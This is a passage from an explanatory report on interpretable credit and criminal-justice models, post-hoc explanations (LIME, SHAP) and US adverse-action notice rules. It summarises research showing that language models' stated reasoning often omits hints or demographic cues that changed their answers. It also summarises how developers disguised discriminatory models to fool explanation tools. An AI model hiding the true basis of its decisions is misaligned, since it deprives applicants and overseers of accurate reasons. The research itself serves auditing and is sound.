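Removing the asthma term might well lower the model's accuracy on the old records, since the asthma patients in those records did get the extra care. The test data contain the same distortion as the training data, so a test score can't reveal the problem. The additive model didn't show why asthma seemed protective either, and the doctors had to supply the explanation. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) makes the general point that a transparent model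 shows which correlations it uses, but not whether they are causal.

In criminal justice, the comparison has mostly been with COMPAS. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used the records of 7,214 Broward County defendants. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years for 65.4% of them. A linear rule with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was right for 66.8%, and a more flexible model with seven inputs was right for 65.2%. Rudin reports that the CORELS rule list also has similar error rates to COMPAS on data from the county.

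Matching COMPAS isn't impressive if COMPAS is wrong about a third of the time. COMPAS is also a poor example of a complex model, since experts designed it by hand from questionnaires. The flexible model didn't beat the two-input rule either, which is more relevant here. Age and criminal record seem to contain most of the information in these records that helps predict a future arrest.

The simple rules also leave less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff enter 1% of them incorrectly, nearly three in four questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. Rudin notes that such errors have sometimes changed bail decisions. Tests on clean data would not measure the accuracy lost to these errors.

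For credit, the main early test was a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a prize. She says interpretable models performed no worse than black boxes on these data. She isn't a neutral judge, since she competed, but the result is at least evidence from real lending.

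### Accuracy gaps measured in 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons find either no gap or a small but real one. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce AUC figures from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that contains the EBM. XGBoost, in the fourth column, is a popular black-box method that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
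|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matched or beat every competitor. The EBM's developers reported these figures, but Liyanage and Thayasivam got similar results when they trained EBMs themselves (0.929, 0.887 and 0.983).

An independent comparison was less favourable. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested four types of black box on real datasets covering subjects such as spam, wine quality and diabetes. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves and 0.883 for a linear model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap between the additive model and the black boxes to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another.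 Their additive model had no terms for pairs of inputs, so an EBM might have closed part of the gap.

None of their datasets concerned lending, hiring or criminal justice. They left out a standard credit dataset because most of its columns had only two possible values, which made it unsuitable for comparing curves. The result is therefore good evidence that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy lenders would lose by using them.

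### What 0.017 of AUC means for borrowers

A gap of 0.017 sounds trivial. To see what it could mean, suppose that 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them would default, and the lender refuses the 2,000 with the highest risk scores. Suppose also that the scores of good payers and defaulters each follow a bell curve of the same width. The two AUC values then lead to these results:

| | Additive model (0.900) | Black box (0.917) |
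|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 764 | 802 |
| Defaulters approved | 236 | 198 |
| Good payers refused | 1,236 | 1,198 |

With the additive model, the lender wrongly refuses 38 more good payers and approves 38 more people who default. The two numbers are equal because the lender always refuses 2,000 people. Near these AUCs, a difference of 0.01 changes each number by about 22. For weaker models, with AUCs of 0.750 and 0.767, the difference would be about 26 people instead of 38.

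If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses nine, as in the earlier example, the black box earns 6,020 units and the additive model 5,640. That 6% drop in earnings would matter to a lender, and being refused would presumably matter to the 38 good payers. A gap of this size should not be dismissed, but a lender can train both models on its own data to find out whether the gap exists there, rather than assuming it does.

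### Where the accuracy is lost

An average gap in accuracy doesn't show which cases cause it. Pollack and colleagues identified those cases in a study of kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Organizations normally offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, but nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach a patient, often because finding someone to accept them takes too long. The researchers wanted to predict which kidneys nobody would accept within the first 100 offers, so that staff could consider offering those out of order.

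Their system combines a decision tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each model makes a recommendation only if it would stay the same throughout the 99% confidence interval for its prediction. If both models make the same recommendation, or only one makes a recommendation, the system follows it. Otherwise, it sends the kidney for individual review. The study used XGBoost in place of that review.

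On 21,574 test kidneys, the system was right in 80.2% of cases and XGBoost alone in 81.5%. The researchers counted leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order as twice as bad as diverting an easy one. With errors weighted this way, the system's total was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's. But the two interpretable models confidently agreed on 79.4% of the kidneys, and there the system was almost as accurate as XGBoost (84.9% against 85.3%). About two-thirds of the extra weighted error came from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one of the two models was confident. XGBoost also did badly on these, with about 65% accuracy.

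This suggests an institution could use readable rules for the clear cases and spend its experts' time on the rest. The remaining loss of accuracy could still matter to patients. Among 2,738 discarded kidneys outside the lowest-quality group, the system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079. Nobody knows how many of the extra 159 would have been transplanted.

The readable rules also let the researchers question the data. They had an AI agent compare 113 rules with the medical literature, and it proposed reversing eight. Six of these concerned kidneys with acute injury, which surgeons have often turned down but which recent studies suggest can work well. Doctors would have to confirm the proposals. If they did, some of XGBoost's advantage might come from predicting past mistakes more accurately.

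### How short can a credit rule be?

*How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) tests how much performance an interpretable equation for loan default loses as it is simplified in stages. It measures performance with PR-AUC, which suits rare outcomes. On the paper's loan data, guessing would score about 0.10 and a perfect model would score 1.

Cutting the equation from 42 inputs to about seven lowered its score only from 0.886 to 0.885. Keeping the direction of each input's effect but not its strength reduced the score to 0.642, and turning each input into a yes-or-no condition with points reduced it to 0.329. The loss was much smaller on a second dataset, about credit-card default, where the full equation scored 0.380, the version with directions only 0.381, and the points version 0.303.

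The collapse on the loan data probably exaggerates how much accuracy a scorecard would lose. Lumadjeng and colleagues split each input at its median, whereas a scorecard developer would look for better cutoffs and might use several bands. Their loan data also include facts that a lender can't know when someone applies, such as the interest received so far. Still, the results suggest that dropping weak inputs is much safer than reducing a continuous measure such as income to "high" or "low". The study didn't include a black box, so it measures the accuracy lost by shortening a rule rather than by choosing an interpretable model.

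### Who gets the readable part?

A hybrid model applies readable rules to some people and sends everyone else to a black box. This can preserve accuracy, but only some people get a decision they can follow. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example trained on the COMPAS records. It has rules for people aged 30 or over with no more than three prior crimes, and for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest decides all other cases, including everyone under 24.

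The researchers trained thousands of hybrids with four methods on three datasets, then compared how often the readable part made the decision for people in different groups. The differences tended to be largest when the readable part handled between a quarter and three-quarters of people, and sometimes approached 100 percentage points. In the COMPAS data, one method generally used the readable part less often for African-American defendants than for other groups. Chance also affected which part handled a person's case, since equally accurate hybrids could send the same person to different parts.

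When the researchers limited this difference between groups to five percentage points during training, the gap on new cases shrank considerably and accuracy hardly changed. A court or bank that uses a hybrid model should therefore report how many people get the readable part and who they are.

### The work of building an interpretable model

Computing time is rarely the main obstacle for an additive model. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM on the income data in about four minutes with standard settings, and in 26 seconds after tuning. Expert time is harder to find. Someone has to decide what "interpretable" should mean for the task, prepare meaningful inputs and check whether the patterns make sense. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before software helped. She concedes that many organizations have no analysts with the right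 training.

She argues that this work can improve accuracy enough to justify the effort. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, her team used free-text repair notes and cable records going back to the 1890s. The accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team made larger gains by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, and its most accurate final models were simple.

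The grid project is a good reason to build an interpretable model first, but it doesn't settle which model a lender should finally use. Once the interpretable model has exposed the errors in the data, the lender can correct them and train a black box on the corrected version. If the black box is then slightly more accurate, the lender still has to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

Vendors have a commercial incentive to prefer black boxes. A vendor can charge for every score from a secret model, but would struggle to sell a four-line rule list that anybody can copy. Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker version seems more workable,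 because a regulator can't easily prove that no interpretable model would match a black box, but it can ask for the results of a serious attempt. The applicant and the regulator would then know how much accuracy the lender gained by using a secret or complex model.

### Text, images and language models

Most of this evidence concerns data in tables. Zapata Gonzalez accepts Rudin's argument for tables but says the trade-off is harder to avoid with images and natural language. A single pixel or word means little on its own. For example, a scorecard that gave points for the word "Python" in a CV would reward an applicant who wrote "no experience with Python". The Rashomon argument is also weaker here, because it depends on there being a simple model close to every good complex one, and no list of word scores comes close to a model that accounts for context.

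Rudin thinks interpretability is possible even for images. She describes neural networks that identify a bird by comparing its parts with examples from the training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. The network adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. These networks were roughly as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But a neural network still produces the similarity scores, and a person can't check why two throats are scored as similar.

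An employer could avoid the problem by asking applicants for structured facts, such as licences held and years of relevant work, and scoring them with a scorecard. It could also have a language model extract these facts from CVs. The scoring would be easy to follow, and applicants could correct the extracted facts, though the extraction would remain opaque. Either way, the employer would lose any useful information found only in the free text.

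Employers often don't know how much that information improves accuracy. An employer can't tell whether switching from a language model to a scorecard would reduce accuracy unless it records who later did well in the job and tests the model's scores against those records.

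## Can an explanation computed after the decision be trusted?

A lender that uses a black-box model can run a second method on it to work out why it refused someone. Two of the most popular, LIME and SHAP, are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to one applicant's score. SHAP can reliably show how an applicant's score differs from the scores of a particular comparison group, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should change. Neither method can show that a model doesn't discriminate.

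### LIME: a simple model near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the idea that a model too complicated to follow as a whole may still behave simply around one person. For the applicant whom the invented scorecard refused with 290 points, it would work like this:

1. The software invents several thousand applicants by varying her credit history, card use and payment record.
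2. It asks the lender's model to score each of them.
3. It gives each invented applicant a weight, which is larger the more they resemble her.
4. It fits a short linear formula to the weighted scores. The numbers in that formula are the explanation.

If *f* is the lender's model and *g* the short formula, LIME looks for the *g* that minimizes

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over the invented applicants *z*, π(*z*) is the weight for resemblance, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that keeps the formula short.

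On the scorecard, LIME should roughly recover the true weights of 10, −2 and 40, because the scorecard is itself a linear formula. On a black box, its explanation depends on how much the invented applicants differ from the real one. Suppose a model deducts 50 points from anyone who uses more than 60% of their card limit and otherwise ignores card use. If the invented applicants all use between 70% and 90%, LIME will give card use no weight, even though they all lose 50 points for it. If they use between 40% and 100%, LIME will show a small penalty for every extra percentage point instead of a single deduction above 60%.

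Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even among applicants similar to the person. They suggested measuring how well the short formula reproduces the model's scores for the invented applicants and showing the user the result.

LIME can still expose a bad model that looks good on accuracy alone. In one example, a program sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

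### SHAP: splitting the difference from a baseline

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives SHAP from Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group, called the baseline or background.

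Let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the inputs in the set *S* take the applicant's values and the comparison group supplies the rest. With *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The second bracket is the change in the score when input *i* joins the inputs already in *S*. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. The formula therefore averages an input's effect over every order in which the software could add the inputs.

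When inputs interact, the number of points attributed to each can depend on the order in which the software changes them. Suppose the lender adds a rule that deducts 60 points from anyone who has less than 10 years of credit history and also uses more than 60% of their card limit. The software compares the refused applicant, who has six years and 80%, with someone who has 12 years and 40%. If the software switches to her credit history first, the deduction applies only when it also switches to her card use, so it attributes all 60 points to card use. In the opposite order, it attributes them all to credit history. SHAP averages the two results and attributes 30 points to each input.

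Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to split a score into a sum of contributions that has three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the score and the baseline. A missing input gets zero. And if the model changes so that an input matters more regardless of the other inputs, its contribution can't go down.

### The same refusal with two leading reasons

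The original scorecard has no interactions, so each contribution is just the input's weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant and the comparison group's average. Take a new pool of applicants, of whom the lender approves 60%. The average applicant has 12 years of history and uses 40% of their limit, and 75% of applicants have missed no payment. This gives an average of 420 points. Approved applicants average 16 years and 45%, and 90% of them have missed no payment, for an average of 456 points. (Their longer histories make up for their slightly higher card use.)

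| | Against the average applicant (420) | Against the average approved applicant (456) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history, 6 years | −60 | −100 |
| Card use, 80% | −80 | −70 |
| No missed payment | +10 | +4 |
| Total | −130 | −166 |

The leading reason for the refusal is card use in the first column and short credit history in the second, even though the applicant and the scorecard are the same. Both columns are correct. Lundberg and Lee's proof that the answer is unique applies only after someone has chosen a comparison group.

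*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the choice of comparison group should depend on the question. A refused applicant usually wants to know what separates her from people who got the loan. A comparison with all applicants can mislead her. For example, it could suggest that an input helps her when it counts against her relative to successful applicants. The average case may also be atypical, as Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn about patients in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*.

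To explain a credit refusal, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with one reference case. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares the applicant with applicants who passed. It also points out that contributions which add up exactly don't prove that the lender chose an appropriate reference.

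A lender that compares a refused applicant with approved applicants must still choose which approved applicants to use. The average one scores 76 points above the threshold, and the lender doesn't require 16 years of history. Someone with eight years of history, 45% card use and no missed payments scores exactly 380, the minimum for approval. Compared with that person, the refused applicant loses 20 points for history, 70 for card use and none for payments. This comparison seems more useful to her because it shows what separates her from someone who only just passed. The lender should fix its reference in advance and state it in the explanation. Otherwise it could choose the reference that gives the least embarrassing reason in each case.

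The lender also has to decide how to describe the reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a large contribution from card borrowing doesn't show whether the balance is too high or the limit too low. The refused applicant owes $4,000 on a $5,000 limit, so either description would fit.

### When explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

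The researchers then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. One covered 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores, and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants. When the methods explained a neural network trained to reproduce the COMPAS risk category, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods tended to disagree more on the German credit data, which had 20 inputs, than on the COMPAS data, which had seven. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about simpler logistic regressions.

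Some disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Two of the six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared were the gradient, which is how much the score changes per unit of an input, and the gradient multiplied by the applicant's value. Even on the scorecard, where anyone can check the arithmetic, they give different results from SHAP:

| | Credit history | Card use | No missed payment |
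|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +10 | −2 | +40 |
| Gradient × value | +60 | −160 | +40 |
| SHAP, against the average applicant | −60 | −80 | +10 |

Payments rank first under one method, and card use ranks first under the other two. Credit history counts for the applicant in the second row and against her in the third, because six years of history is better than none but worse than average. All of these numbers are correct, but a refusal letter that reported "credit history: +60" would mislead most readers.

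In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons they gave were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%) and that one explanation fitted their intuition (32%). The second reason is worrying because people looking for hidden faults in a model need explanations that can contradict their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more accurate.

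*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. A lender would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either answers the applicant's question.

### A discriminatory model can pass

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, examined what happens when a developer, unlike the honest lender discussed so far, wants to hide discrimination from a customer or regulator. They started with models that based decisions only on a protected trait, which was race for the COMPAS records and a dataset on crime in US communities, and sex for the German credit data. They then built disguised versions of these models and checked which input LIME and SHAP ranked first for people or communities the developer hadn't used in building the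 model.

| Share of cases where the disguise moved the top rank away from race or sex | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

These figures are for disguises that used one harmless input as a decoy. With two decoys, the disguise fooled SHAP less often, in 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data. The models built to fool SHAP also made the same decisions as the openly discriminatory ones in only 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas those built to fool LIME matched them every time.

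The experiment shows that an innocuous explanation doesn't prove a model is free of discrimination when the developer has a motive to deceive. It doesn't show that lenders disguise their models, or that LIME and SHAP usually miss discrimination in models that nobody has disguised. An auditor could have caught the experiment's models by comparing their decisions about real people, because a model that decides entirely by race produces an obvious difference between groups.

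### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's attribution score can be no better than a guess at how changing that feature would change the decision. A refused applicant might reasonably read "card use: −80" as advice to use her card less, but the score may not support that inference.

Two models might differ only in how they score card use. The applicant's card use is 80%, and she is compared with someone at 40%. The first model deducts two points for each percentage point, so her card use puts her 80 points behind. The second deducts a total of 100 points between 40% and 70%, then gives back two points for each percentage point above 70%, which also puts her 80 points behind. SHAP therefore reports −80 for both models. But if she cuts her card use to 75%, her score rises by 10 points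 under the first model and falls by 10 under the second.

The theorem generalizes this example to attribution methods with two properties. The method must be complete, meaning that its contributions add up to the difference from the baseline. It must also be linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each contribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method. The theorem then makes two assumptions:

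- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the comparison group includes values outside the range she is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in either of two ways within that range and to make up the difference outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues say that reasonably complex neural networks meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with an input. Call the guaranteed rate of correct answers for falling models the sensitivity, and the guaranteed rate for rising models the specificity. Under these assumptions,

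specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule guaranteed to recognize at least 90% of falling cases can therefore be guaranteed to recognize no more than 10% of rising ones. Someone who ignored the attribution and guessed "falling" 90% of the time would do just as well.

This result describes the worst case. It doesn't apply to the scorecard, because a linear model's slope can't change as the second model's does. A lender could also rule out the second model by requiring that more card use never raises the score. But even then the size of the effect could mislead. A model that deducted 80 points between 40% and 70% and nothing above 70% would also produce −80, but cutting card use from 80% to 75% wouldn't raise the applicant's score.

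Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem also arises in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and explained 20 cases per network. The tasks included judging whether raising an input slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, though not reliably, and every method did badly on images.

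They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model again with changed inputs. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of models that were sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms, provided that the models' outputs couldn't change too abruptly. A lender's computer can easily handle that many runs. Answering a single applicant's question often takes even less computation, because the lender can enter 75% instead of 80% and see the new score. Counterfactual explanations use the same idea.

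### How much better methods help

Defenders of attribution can answer some of these criticisms, including the one about random error. With 40 inputs there are about a trillion possible sets, so general-purpose versions of SHAP only sample them, and two runs can give different answers. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which avoids this sampling error by computing the values exactly for models built from decision trees, such as the 500-tree ensemble. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease dataset with reasonable precision. TreeExplainer was far faster, and it generally beat the alternatives on 21 measures of explanation quality.

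TreeExplainer can also separate interactions from the effects of single inputs. For the lender with the extra 60-point rule, ordinary SHAP hides the rule by adding 30 points to the penalty for history and 30 to the penalty for card use. The interaction version would show the 60 points as a joint effect of history and card use, which is closer to what happened.

Even with exact arithmetic, someone still has to choose the comparison group, and the explanation can change after the lender retrains its model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists retraining as a separate source of variation. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that SHAP explanations can be unstable for people near the decision boundary. A small error matters most for those applicants.

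Another reply is to test explanations and use only those that pass. Selbæk and Hammer, whose comparison of black boxes with additive models appeared earlier, developed a test based on a simple idea: if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, the test goes as follows:

1. Compute the contributions for many people in the training data.
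2. For each input, average the contributions of people with similar values. This gives a curve that shows, for example, the typical contribution at each level of card use.
3. For a new person, read one number off each curve and add them up.
4. Compare the total with what the black box actually predicts.

Across 13 real datasets, the predictor rebuilt from SHAP reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, compared with 54% for LIME. Much of LIME's shortfall came from understating the size of effects. When the researchers rescaled the curves, SHAP reached 82% and LIME 76%. As a check, they shuffled the values in each SHAP curve so that they no longer matched the right inputs, and the rebuilt predictor did worse than always guessing the average.

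The SHAP predictor was also nearly as accurate as the black boxes on the real outcomes, with an AUC only 0.022 lower. Selbæk and Hammer take this as support for combining an accurate black box with explanations. The result is encouraging, but the data weren't about lending. The test also measures how well explanations describe a model across many people, so a method could pass it and still give one applicant a misleading reason.

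SHAP did better than LIME in this test, whereas LIME sometimes did much better in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. The results are compatible because Selbæk and Hammer tested whether explanations can reproduce a model's predictions overall, while Bilodeau and colleagues tested what happens when one person's input changes a little. A lender that reports a "fidelity score" for its explanations should therefore say which of these the score measures.

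Some measures of explanation quality give worse explanations higher scores. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures scored the intact version higher. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, and faithfulness correlation, an established measure, did so 98% of the time. Two measures that favor explanations concentrated on a few inputs scored the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. A short list of reasons is easier to read, but its length is not evidence that it is accurate.

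### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model that screens CVs or loan applications can give reasons for its decisions in fluent sentences, without LIME or SHAP. It may write them before its answer, as step-by-step reasoning, or afterwards, when someone asks. In both cases the explanation is also model output, and it may leave out what actually changed the answer.

Researchers can test this by changing one thing in the prompt and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

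Hiring experiments have found the same kind of omission. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several leading models CVs along with realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. The models could infer a candidate's background from clues such as their college, and the bias didn't show in the models' written reasoning.

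Stated reasoning isn't always so unreliable. The evaluation organization METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that models can easily use the simple hints in such tests without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work through them, the reasoning nearly always revealed their use. Newer models may also be more consistent. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models gave contradictory answers to a question and its reverse, and justified both. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

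METR's result gives a rejected job applicant only limited reassurance, because a model doesn't need a long calculation to be swayed by a name, a college or the order of two CVs. These influences are therefore the easiest to leave out of an explanation. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so an employer would need to repeat the tests on the model it uses now.

When a language model refuses a credit application and writes in the refusal letter that the applicant uses 80% of her card limit, she can check that figure against her records. But the figure can be accurate without being the reason the model refused her, and a fluent explanation is not evidence that it was. The lender can test whether card use was the reason by running the application again with lower card use, several times if the model's answers vary.

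The lender should check the score as well as the decision, because changing a factor that genuinely contributed to a refusal doesn't always reverse it. On the scorecard, cutting card use from 80% to 45% would raise the applicant from 290 points to 360, which is still a refusal. If changing the factor named in the letter hardly moves the score, the letter is probably wrong. One model that Roy and colleagues tested still shortlisted a CV every time after they removed three required qualifications. If that model rejected a similar candidate and the explanation cited a missing qualification, the employer would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

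Rerunning the application with changed details can disprove a stated reason, but it won't reveal an influence that nobody thinks to vary. Keeping the language model out of the decision is safer. A scorecard or additive model can make the decision and supply the reasons, with the exact contribution of each to the score, and the language model can turn them into plain sentences. Ordinary software can then check that every figure in the letter matches the applicant's file. If the language model is given only the application and the word "refused", it can only guess at the reasons, because it has no access to the scoring.

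## What must a refused applicant be told, and does it help?

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give specific, accurate main reasons. In the European Union, an applicant can ask how an automated system used their data to reach the decision. Neither right clearly requires the lender to say what would have got the applicant the loan, which is probably what they most want to know. US lenders have sent notices of their reasons since the 1970s, but there is hardly any evidence on whether the notices help people correct errors or succeed in later applications.

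### The reasons a US lender must give

Two federal statutes apply. One is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented by Regulation B, which normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the principal reasons or explains how to ask for them. It must also send one when it closes an existing customer's account or worsens its terms. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

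The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when the decision draws on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance and usually no more than four. It must also name the bureau, so that the applicant can get a free copy of her file and dispute mistakes. Employers, landlords and insurers that use consumer reports must also give notice under this act, whereas the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only creditors.

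A lender can't always use one list of reasons for both statutes. An applicant's bureau score might be low because of an old unpaid bill, while the lender refused her because her card use lowered her score on its own scorecard. She needs to know about the bill to check her credit file, and about her card use to understand the refusal.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, says in a Federal Register circular that having to explain credit refusals makes it harder for lenders to discriminate (CFPB, 2024). It adds that these notices help refused applicants correct the lender's mistakes or improve their credit.

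### From a score to reason codes

The official interpretations of Regulation B describe two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each input with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. On the invented scorecard, where she has 290 points and needs 380, the first method works like this:

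1. The lender subtracts her points on each input from the average applicant's. In the pool of applicants described earlier, she is 80 points behind on card use, 60 behind on credit history and 10 ahead on payments.
2. It drops payments, because they didn't count against her, and ranks the other two.
3. It looks up the code for each remaining input. Each code has a ready-made sentence, such as "balance too high compared with card limit" or "credit history too short".
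4. It prints the sentences in the notice. The official interpretations advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

The earlier comparison with someone who only just passed showed that the second method gives the same order. But a comparison with the average approved applicant put credit history first. The interpretations allow other methods if the results are substantially similar to those of the two they describe, so a lender that used this comparison might have trouble defending it.

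A black-box model has no table of points, so the lender has to estimate how much each input contributed, using a method such as SHAP. The estimates depend on which group the applicant is compared with. In *Supervisory Highlights: Advanced Technologies Special Edition* (January 2025), the CFPB reported that its examiners had directed lenders with complex models to test and validate how they chose the reasons they gave applicants.

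Even when a notice is accurate, the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor matters, how much it counted or how far the applicant was from approval. She could read "balance too high compared with card limit", pay her balance down to 45% of the limit, apply again with 360 points and get the same notice.

### What the withdrawn circulars said about complex models

In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if its model is too complex for it to identify them. A lender's failure to understand its own technology is not a defence. The CFPB also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

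Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, dealt with reasons that are too vague or wrong. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders might tick whichever comes closest. The CFPB said this breaks the law if the reason isn't the real one. The invented lender could easily make this mistake, because the checklist has no entry for card use but does include "excessive obligations in relation to income". If the lender ticked that box, the notice would be false, since the scorecard doesn't use income. The lender would have to write the true reason under "other".

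The circular's examples concern data that applicants may not know a lender has. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't a specific enough reason to give her. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" probably isn't specific enough either. The lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods, or whatever detail led to the cut.

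The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores for hiring and promotion (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). But the circulars had only interpreted the law and created no duties of their own. NCLC (2025), a US consumer law centre, points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations didn't change. A lender using a black-box model therefore still has to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once because it objected to issuing guidance of this kind, and its notice didn't criticize the content of any of them.

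The withdrawal may matter more for enforcement. According to NCLC, the CFPB said it was reducing its own enforcement and largely leaving the work to others. Other federal agencies and state authorities can still act, and applicants can sue. But an applicant can rarely tell that the reason in her letter is false, because she would need access to the model. An examiner can get that access without a lawsuit, so fewer examinations probably mean that more inaccurate notices go undetected.

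### The EU ruling on a €10 phone contract

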